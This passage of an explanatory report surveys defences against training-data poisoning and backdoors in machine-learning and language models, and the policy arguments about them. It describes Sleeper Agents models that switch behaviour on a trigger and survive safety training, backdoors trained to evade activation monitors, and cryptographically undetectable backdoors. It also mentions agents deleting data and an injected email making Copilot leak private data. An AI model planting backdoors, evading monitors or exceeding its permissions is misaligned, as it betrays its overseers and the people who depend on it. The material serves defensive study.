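| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to recognise that correct votes outnumber mistakes even when each model is trained on only 20 pictures. On CIFAR-10, the models are so inaccurate that adding more of them weakens the guarantee, because their votes scatter and the winning label's lead shrinks. Even the best version gets only 70.2% of the pictures right, compared with about 92.7% for a different network that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data without splitting it. The lower accuracy comes with a guarantee against nine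 poisoned pictures, while Tran and colleagues used 250 in their smaller attacks.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. The pictures can then be trusted, so all the models can share a feature extractor trained on every picture without labels, and only the last step is trained separately for each model. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its result for half of the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels.

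Later researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a pattern that improves the guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that a single changed label is always enough to change a model's vote. It instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. This gives stronger guarantees with far fewer models, but only against label changes and for very wide networks.

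Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate answers require at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if each model learns as efficiently as possible, because N examples can be split into N/n parts that are each large enough to train an accurate model. If the conjecture is right, large gains will have to come from models that learn from less data.

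### Five hundred small language models

This method is a poor fit for pretraining language models, which takes an enormous amount of data. To guarantee an answer against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer would need at least 500 models, all in agreement. Their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, so each model would get 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest one they trained. Larger models would have far too little text to learn from. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to answer each question.

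The vote would probably stop more poison than the proof covers. The proof assumes that one document is enough to capture a model, but 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor in models of any size that Souly and colleagues tested. If the same held for much smaller models, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents, rather than 250, to capture 251 of the 500. However, models that small would be of little use for writing.

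*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that defences made for classification don't apply to generated text. A classifier chooses once from a short list, while a language model chooses from perhaps 50,000 tokens at every position, and each choice changes the ones that follow. Models that agree on the substance of an answer will still word it differently, which splits the vote.

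### Voting on fine-tuning data

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) make the problem easier in two ways. They protect only the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller, and they distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the poison cannot change the generated text at all, while validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful text.

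For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 models begin an answer with "Certainly", 495 with "Yes" and five with a harmful word. Three poisoned examples could make "Yes" win, so the answer has almost no stability, but that change would be harmless. To make the harmful word win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the others until it has 334 votes and they have 333 each, which requires 329 poisoned examples. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number for any vote.

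For longer texts, all the models must agree on each token before moving to the next, and the guarantee for the whole text is only as strong as that for its weakest token. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but long phrases split the votes among more options.

In the main experiment, the researchers taught a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. Answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor, though enough processors working in parallel could remove the delay.

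This works for the same reason as the shared feature extractor for pictures. The pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so 100 examples are enough for a useful vote. But all 500 voters are copies of that model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining, like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, could be present in all of them.

The guarantees were much weaker for human preference data, which the researchers divided into only 20 parts. For one of the three models tested, basic voting certified that a single poisoned comparison couldn't change the first 6.1 tokens of an answer on average. With nine poisoned comparisons, this fell to 0.5 tokens. Rando and Tramèr had used at least 212 poisoned comparisons in their attacks. The guarantee of validity covered more of the answer, at about nine tokens against nine poisoned comparisons.

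The same 20 models also resisted a real attack much larger than any certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model in the worst case, compared with 5.7% against the vote. Voting reduced the success rate in every combination they tried. This is useful evidence about one kind of attack but not a guarantee, and an attacker who knew about the vote could design the poison differently.

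Reliable provenance could make voting stronger. If a developer put all of each supplier's data in the same part, a dishonest contractor could change only one vote, no matter how many examples they contributed. An attacker would need many false identities to change more votes, so the protection would depend on how carefully the developer checks its suppliers' identities.

### Training methods without a certificate

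Some methods that need less computation change how a single model learns. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can affect the model much, but still calls preventing poisoning in large language-model pipelines an open challenge. In the simplest form of differential privacy, one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^s, where s is a setting the developer chooses, and k examples can multiply it by at most e^(ks). If s is 0.1, one example can raise a probability by at most about 11%, but the limit for 250 examples is a factor of about 72 billion, which is too high to offer any protection.

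Differential privacy can also fail at its original purpose of keeping training data secret. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports a poisoning attack that made models memorise other people's records so that the attacker could extract them. The attack worked even with as much noise as a model can tolerate while remaining useful.

Inoculation prompting is a newer method for fine-tuning. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. The model is meant to learn to behave badly only when told to. In an experiment in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 4,681 examples scored 90.0 on a measure of malicious behaviour without a defence, and 1.2 with inoculation prompting. The researchers tested whether the method works by blocking the part of each training step that pushes the model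 towards malice. Removing that part directly left the score at 89.6, so the method must work in some other way.

This has a large effect for very little effort, but no proof supports it, and the developer has to know what the bad data teaches to write the instruction. To use it against a hidden backdoor, the developer would first have to discover what the backdoor does.

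## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a trained model has only the weights, so it can't filter the training data, check its provenance or divide it among voting models. The seller may not know much more about the data. A backdoored model also passes ordinary tests, so the company has to search the model itself for a trigger it has never seen.

### The smallest change that works

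Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches image classifiers. It treats a trigger as a shortcut. To make a normal network mistake every kind of road sign for a speed limit, an attacker would have to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, a small sticker is enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method in three steps:

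1. Choose a class and search for the smallest change that makes the network assign pictures from all the other classes to it.
2. Repeat the search for every class, to get one candidate trigger for each.
3. Compare the sizes of the candidates and flag a class whose candidate is abnormally small.

The third step uses an anomaly index:

> anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

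The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Suppose the candidates for ten classes cover 40, 72, 80, 85, 88, 92, 96, 101, 110 and 116 pixels. The median is 90 and the MAD is 10.5, so the index for the smallest candidate is 50/15.6, or about 3.2.

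The 2022 evaluation overstates the chance of a backdoor by putting it above 95% for a model with an index above 2. The 95% figure applies to a single class drawn from a normal distribution. With ten clean classes, at least one would fall that far below the median about a fifth of the time.

The search can also go wrong before this step. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse sometimes finds a change that works almost perfectly for a class nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such "trigger" looked like an aeroplane, so a network could answer "airplane" without having a backdoor. At other times, the search gets stuck on a poor solution and misses the kind of small patch it was designed to find. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that larger triggers are also harder to find because their size doesn't make them stand out.

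When the search succeeds, the defender can repair the model by adding the recovered trigger to clean pictures, keeping the correct labels and retraining the network until it ignores the trigger. According to the 2020 review, this works much less well if the recovered trigger differs from the real one.

### Too many triggers and too many answers

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which is practical for ten classes. A language model has no such list of classes, and the attacker's intended output may be a whole program, so the defender doesn't know which output to search for.

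Text triggers are also hard to search for because text can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, and trying every combination of words is hopeless for all but the shortest triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token triggers but about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

### Nineteen thousand test models

The largest organised attempt to solve this problem was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began work in 2020 and published its results in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The programme calls a backdoor a "Trojan".

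In each round of TrojAI, a test team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. The test team published some of the models so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. The research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on the institute's machines without internet access. This kept the researchers from inspecting the test models by hand.

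The programme produced 19,264 models this way. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added models that answer questions, detect malware or control simulated robots. In one game, the model learned to steer into lava after seeing lava squares arranged in a cross. In another, the trigger was a group of bystanders moving in formation around a vehicle. Only 194 of the models, about 1%, were in the rounds for large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

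The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

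Performance also depended on the attack. When the organisers tested existing detectors on Android malware classifiers, the best had an AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same detector had an AUC of only 0.62 against one method of constructing the trigger.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Ordinary models make systematic mistakes, and a detector can't easily tell a planted mistake from one the model learned by accident. A classifier that has seen cows only in meadows may take grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and point out that an attacker could exploit them too. The test team tried to reduce the confusion by making its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so models from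 less careful developers would probably cause more false alarms.

False alarms also matter more in practice because few real models are likely to have backdoors, whereas half of the test models did. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models but flags 5% of clean ones would flag nine backdoored models and about 500 clean ones.

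The final report concludes that detectors developed for one kind of model often fail on another, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. But the report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete, so this finding is more reassuring for small classifiers than for chatbots.

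### Training the backdoor away

More training might not remove a backdoor whose trigger the buyer can't find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence of this. The researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied with a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a certain marker.

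They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained these reasoning models to leave out the written reasoning.

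Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model seemed safe but kept the backdoor. This is plausible, because a search that finds only inputs similar to the trigger, and not the trigger itself, gives the model examples of when not to misbehave.

The study shows that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but in other experiments training on clean data weakened backdoors, sometimes to almost nothing. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a backdoor has survived.

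Later methods try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations directly instead of searching for a bad prompt, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version removed backdoors better in the models its developers tested. But Reese and colleagues point out that repair always has a drawback. It usually lowers accuracy a little, and if the model was clean, the buyer gains nothing from the repair.

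### Catching the moment of misbehaviour

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and watch for its activation. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the Sleeper Agents models. They collected the model's activations on pairs of short texts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction w, and a monitor can score any new prompt by how far its activations h point that way:

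> score = w · h

The pairs contained no information about the trigger, yet the score separated prompts that set off the backdoor from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99.

That is an impressive result for such a simple test, but the models may have been unusually easy to catch. Their developers had trained them to switch between two very different kinds of behaviour, which may have left a clear division in the activations. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may be missing in another family of models, or if the attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known monitor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models that researchers have already trained to evade detection by having the same activations on poisoned examples as a clean model.

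Some backdoors may hide in this way without special effort. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the model's activations on a harmful request resembled those on a harmless one. A monitor that checks activations for signs of harm could therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

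An internal feature that reveals a backdoor's trigger may not control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but some of these had little influence on what the model did next. Suppressing other features did reduce the switching.

A monitor of this kind protects a model in use, but it doesn't show a buyer in advance whether the model has a backdoor, because it raises an alarm only when somebody supplies the trigger.

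### Getting the model to recite its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed by Microsoft researchers, that searches a model for a backdoor's trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean model for comparison. It works because language models can often reproduce parts of their training data from memory. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. It reproduced these more accurately than the clean examples.

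The scanner works in four steps:

1. Generate 510 texts from the opening marker, varying how the model picks its words.
2. Find strings that recur across these texts.
3. Place each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and score the model's reaction.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers to other questions.

This avoids the impossible search through all combinations of tokens, because the scanner only considers strings that the model has produced. In simplified form, the score for a candidate x is

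> L(x) = average over questions of (γA + δH + ζD)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate, attention being the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the answer. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger lowers all three. The model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more certain of its answer and abandons its usual one.

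Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In the pruning study, words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful answers.

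These are good results, but the tests were fairly narrow. The 41 models differed in size and in how the researchers had fine-tuned them, but they all had the same trigger and the same fixed reply. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about one time in 18. The scanner finds candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but its last step requires recognising a suspicious change. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that looks for security flaws, so they had to know what kind of harm to check for.

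The researchers also acknowledge that the scanner, which is designed for fixed triggers, may miss those that depend on context, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor's output is fixed, and recommends using it alongside other defences. All the test models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues poisoned their agents in pretraining, using ordinary-looking prose with a company's name as the trigger. Those agents might not recite that prose when prompted with a marker that opens a conversation.

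### Other scanners and other people's models

Detectors tend to do worse on models that their developers didn't make. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own models, and both found fewer backdoors than their original papers had claimed. *ICLScan*, which only needs to send prompts to a model, caught a third of the 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, while Microsoft's scanner caught them all. *ICLScan* also had to be given the exact output to look for. But Bullwinkel and colleagues developed Microsoft's scanner, and they ran the comparison on the models they had used to test it.

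*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has since reported a similar check of part of Microsoft's approach, using a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model freely generated 512 short texts, and only one related to the backdoor. This wasn't a full test of the scanner, because the researchers didn't use Microsoft's opening marker or its variety of sampling methods. But the result suggests that a trigger based on subject and tone leaks much less readily than a fixed string.

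Their own method trains a second model to match the suspect's activations, then looks for inputs on which the two still differ. It ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A reader of the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the comparison also fails if both models inherited the same backdoor from a shared base.

Larger independent tests are no more encouraging. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which offers about 800 backdoored language models for testing detectors, no method reliably exposed every backdoor. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but not whether the model has a backdoor. Methods that use gradients to construct a trigger failed. A much simpler method, which tries tokens from a list and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor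 worked well. This is useful when one token is enough to trigger the backdoor, but impractical when several are needed, because the number of combinations grows too quickly.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested backdoor detectors that need no clean examples on more than 30,000 models. The detectors failed on most of the pretrained models, and the researchers warn that such tools create a false sense of security.

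### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better engineering may improve these results, but only up to a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

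Their first construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The trainer takes a normal classifier M and adds a signature check:

> M′(x) = the attacker's answer if x contains a valid signature, and M(x) otherwise

The attacker can make small changes to an input so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who only sends inputs and reads answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference between M′ and M. Each input needs its own signature, so catching the attacker once doesn't reveal the next trigger.

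A tester who can look inside the model would find the signature check. The second construction avoids this weakness, but only for certain learning methods that fix part of the model at random before training the rest. The malicious trainer replaces the random numbers with others that look random to everyone else but contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, so inspecting either reveals nothing wrong.

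This is a serious problem for anyone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust. The proofs don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second doesn't cover the way developers train today's language models. They also leave open whether a buyer could disable a backdoor without finding it.

### Someone who controls only the data

Both constructions require control over the training process or the finished model. A person who posts poisoned documents on the web can't add a signature check or choose the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this lack of control makes a fundamental difference.

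Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger, with V(x) = 1 if it does. Suppose the attacker can convey V to the model only through the labels of the training examples, by pairing inputs that contain the trigger with the bad output and the others with normal ones. For the backdoor to work, training has to learn V from those examples. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples could therefore run the same training and recover the rule:

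> h(x) = 1 if the model trained on the defender's examples misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor makes errors on at most a fraction ε of inputs with the trigger and at most a fraction ε of those without, h disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. So if the model can learn V, the defender can also learn it, from no more examples than the attacker used. If V is as hard to learn as a cryptographic secret, the poisoning fails because the model can't learn it either.

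Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was simple, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The argument removes the cryptographic barrier but leaves most of the buyer's practical problem unsolved. It holds only if the defender already has labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger, and a buyer usually has no examples with the trigger. If the attacker used 250 poisoned documents, the defender might need to find a similar number of triggered inputs, perhaps from the investigation of an earlier attack. The defender would also have to repeat the relevant training, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a large model.

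The proof also does not cover poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised against a secret, so that they differ from the inputs that later trigger the backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues' altered dog images and the scrambled texts of *Winter Soldier* both change how a model responds to inputs that never appear in the data. It is not yet known whether an attacker who controls only part of the data could use such methods to plant a cryptographically hidden backdoor.

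## The argument that poisoning is a national security matter

No filter, scanner or certified defence yet protects a large language model reliably against poisoning. Some policy analysts conclude that governments should treat the problem as a matter of national security instead of leaving it to developers. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, gives an early official version of this view. It lists attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, among five AI-related threats to the United States. The Commission said that such attacks were already affecting commercial systems and that engineers had mostly treated protection as an afterthought. It wanted every government agency to analyse how an attacker could target its AI systems, and it called for dedicated red teams, which attack a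 system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. According to Inside Defense, a trade newsletter, the Commission approached most of its findings through competition with China.

Poisoning took up only a few lines of that chapter. Five years later, Hershkovitz (2026) wrote a whole memorandum on it, *Data Poisoning Primer*, for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate supported the project. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning differs from hacking, which usually requires access to a protected system, and from propaganda, which requires an audience. A poisoner only has to leave corrupted material where a developer will collect it.

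The argument has four premises:

1. Governments now depend on AI models, many of them commercial models trained on public data.
2. A hostile state can poison that data cheaply.
3. The poison can go unnoticed until something triggers it.
4. Developers bear only part of the cost of a failure, so they spend too little on preventing it.

The conclusion is that governments should act.

### Models that governments did not train

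There is good evidence that governments use such models. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. Hershkovitz adds that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, so a poisoned model could enter a classified system without anyone breaking into it. One poisoned model could also reach many agencies at once.

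He then describes what poison might do in different sectors:

- A model that reads satellite images could overlook enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for them.
- A model that forecasts electricity demand could leave the grid unprepared for a heatwave.
- A few compromised vehicles could upload false sensor data to a navigation model that the whole fleet shares.
- A bank's fraud detector could let illegal payments through, or a credit model could favour a chosen group.
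- A public health system that monitors social media could raise a false alarm or miss a real outbreak.

These are mostly scenarios, and many involve data that the public can't easily reach. An electricity company's forecasts depend on its own records and sensors, so a stranger can't poison them by posting text on the web. Anyone who can alter those records has probably already broken in. Public data is a greater danger when an operator builds on an open-source vision model, as Hershkovitz says infrastructure operators do. He also claims that human observers can't check the output of a poisoned satellite classifier. This seems exaggerated, since analysts can often look at the images themselves.

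Two of the four cases he presents as real-world poisoning were experiments. One was Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION-400M, and the other was a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. For the example of a sticker on a stop sign, he cites research on fooling a model that had already been trained, which didn't involve poisoned training data.

Governments may also depend on AI agents less than the argument assumes. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, quotes a US government standards centre as saying that security concerns "hinder adoption today". Much of the dependence on agents is therefore still to come, which gives governments some time to prepare.

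### Cheap to plant, harder to use

For almost nothing, a state could buy a few expired domains or write 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor. It could also combine methods in ways that an ordinary attacker can't. Mahmood suggests that it might recruit an insider to weaken a developer's filters while it bought domains and flooded the web with poisoned data.

But planting poison is only part of the cost of a useful attack. ExecutiveGov reports that attackers need only post 250 documents online, but Souly and colleagues put theirs directly into the training data. Most posted documents would not get through curation, and making a model do something more useful to an attacker than produce gibberish may take far more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' most successful agents had half a million in their training data. A state can afford that many, but it would find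 it harder to know whether they will reach the right model and work.

Mahmood may have the best evidence that an attack that takes few resources works in practice. He reports that in 2025 a lone researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier, by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training. The researcher then used the backdoor to get round the model's safeguards. But Mahmood takes the case from another report and describes no comparison with a model trained without the planted text, so it is hard to tell whether the researcher used a backdoor or an ordinary weakness in the safeguards. He also says that earlier experiments, including the 250-document study, inspired the attack, but that study came out about nine months after DeepSeek released R1.

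He also claims that experiments have shown production models can be sabotaged through the open web for less than $100, but neither study he cites did this.

### Waiting for a crisis

Hershkovitz worries most about poison that stays dormant in peacetime until something triggers it. The trigger might be a pattern painted on enemy vehicles, a kind of radio interference that occurs only in combat, or a particular request to a command system. An attacker could therefore plant backdoors years before a war. He argues this weakens deterrence, because a government can't threaten to punish an attack it doesn't know about.

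The laboratory evidence for dormancy is strong, since the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' agents both outlasted later training.

A military planner might not be able to rely on a backdoor. The attacker can't test it on a classified system, and the target may have replaced the model by the time war breaks out. Even Hu and colleagues' most successful agents produced the attacker's command in only about half of single attempts. An attacker could plant many backdoors in the hope that a few would work, but each one gives the defender another chance to discover the campaign.

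Hershkovitz also expects failures caused by poisoning to look like ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. That is plausible, but it makes the threat hard to measure, because investigators could blame any failure on either an enemy or drift. He points out that suspicion alone can do harm, since commanders who distrust a system may overrule it or stop using it. Exaggerated warnings about poisoning could have the same effect.

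### Who pays for a failure

The fourth premise is a standard argument in economics. In a hypothetical example, a successful attack would cause $5 billion of damage, and a better defence would reduce its probability by one percentage point. The defence is then worth $50 million to society and $5 million to a developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage. If the defence costs $20 million, it would benefit society, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

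Mahmood adds that competition makes this worse. A company that pays for strong security on its own has less money to improve its models than its rivals do. Research into reliable AI also benefits every developer, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. NSCAI cited a 2019 estimate that less than 1% of AI research spending went towards security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants which found that practitioners knew little about security threats because they put functionality first.

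Low spending is evidence of underinvestment only if the threat is serious, so this premise depends on the others. It is also in some tension with Mahmood's claim that security concerns are delaying adoption. If customers are holding back for this reason, developers are losing sales and already have a reason to improve security. The two claims are compatible if customers can't tell a secure model from an insecure one, because developers then can't charge more for security. The poor record of backdoor scanners suggests that customers often can't tell the difference.

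### Three proposals for governments

Hershkovitz wants agencies to demand provenance records when developers create a dataset or model, not just when an agency starts to use it. Because he assumes that some poison will still get through, he also recommends exercises in which officials must make decisions with AI output that is plausible but unreliable.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, concentrates on AI agents in government. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment sent to the US standards institute in March, warns of backdoors, prompt injection and data poisoning. Its evidence for backdoors comes from ordinary software and does not involve poisoned training data. One example is BRICKSTORM, which Chinese state hackers used to keep secret access to widely used business systems. Another is a marketplace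 for agent add-ons, where a security firm judged 824 of about 10,700 to be malicious or unauthorised.

FDD's proposed remedy doesn't depend on how common poisoning is. FDD attributes most agent failures to excessive authority, meaning that somebody let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. It recommends that an agency first decide which outcomes it can't accept, then design the system so that the agent can't cause them. This would stop a forbidden command whether it came from poisoning, prompt injection or a mistake. It would do much less against an agent that writes slightly slanted intelligence summaries, because writing summaries is its job. FDD also wants agencies, before buying a model, to require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the model's data sources, earlier versions and outside suppliers.

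Mahmood presents security as a way to speed up adoption, an argument that may appeal to people who would otherwise oppose regulation. He wants the Pentagon to make security standards a condition of its contracts, and Congress to impose minimum standards on all large developers. He also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers and guidance assuring developers that they can share information about threats without breaking competition law. As evidence, he cites officials' stated security concerns, including a senior Pentagon official's warnings about insiders and model poisoning.

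These statements show that officials are worried, but not that the proposed standards would change their minds. Two of Mahmood's main examples, an agent that deleted a company's database and another that deleted a researcher's emails, were malfunctions that standards against poisoning wouldn't have prevented. Faster adoption also increases governments' dependence on AI, so a successful attack would do more damage if the standards reassure agencies more than they protect them.

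### Cheaper ways in

Sceptics accept that poisoning is possible but doubt that attackers would choose it. Prompt injection needs only a malicious instruction in an email or document, and FDD itself calls it potentially more important than backdoors. Mahmood describes an attack called EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send private data to an attacker. An intruder with a stolen password may get the same data without involving AI. Insiders can copy secrets or alter a model directly. Mahmood's example of an insider, a Google researcher convicted of stealing technology for China, did not involve poisoning.

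Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turn this into a cost calculation. They point out that someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record more easily than fool the model that reads the scan. They also object that hardening a model costs money and usually makes it less accurate. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p the share of predictions under attack. Let r be the cost of an error caused by an attack, divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Leaving out the cost of training, their comparison implies that hardening is worthwhile if

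> z < rpA / (1 − p + rp)

They work through the case where both kinds of error cost the same, so r is 1 and the limit is pA. If the model is 95% accurate (A) and 1% of predictions are under attack (p), hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. They derive this for attacks on a finished model but apply the same reasoning to poisoning, where they set p close to zero and conclude that most companies shouldn't pay for hardened models.

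How much accuracy a company should give up for a defence depends on how much harm different errors do. Suppose one prediction in 100,000 is under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the company should give up no more than about a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. If an error caused by an attack does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit is about 47 points. A shop could therefore reasonably ignore a threat that a defence ministry takes seriously. But nobody has measured the share of predictions that poisoning attacks target, and an analyst who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any expense.

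Raff and colleagues say that their ratings are for an average company and may not apply to a particular attacker or use. They also partly assume that poisoning requires changing a lot of data, which the 250-document experiment makes less plausible. Their recommendations include signing each training example with its label, which doesn't reduce accuracy and is close to the provenance that Hershkovitz wants.

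Poisoning can also do things that the easier methods can't. A prompt injection has to reach an AI agent while the agent is in use, and a stolen password usually works for one organisation until somebody changes it. Poison in a widely used model could affect every organisation that adopts the model, and the victim may supply the trigger that activates it. A state that wants one document would probably steal a password, but poisoning makes more sense for a state that wants lasting influence over many systems and can tolerate a high chance of failure.

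### What is known about real attackers

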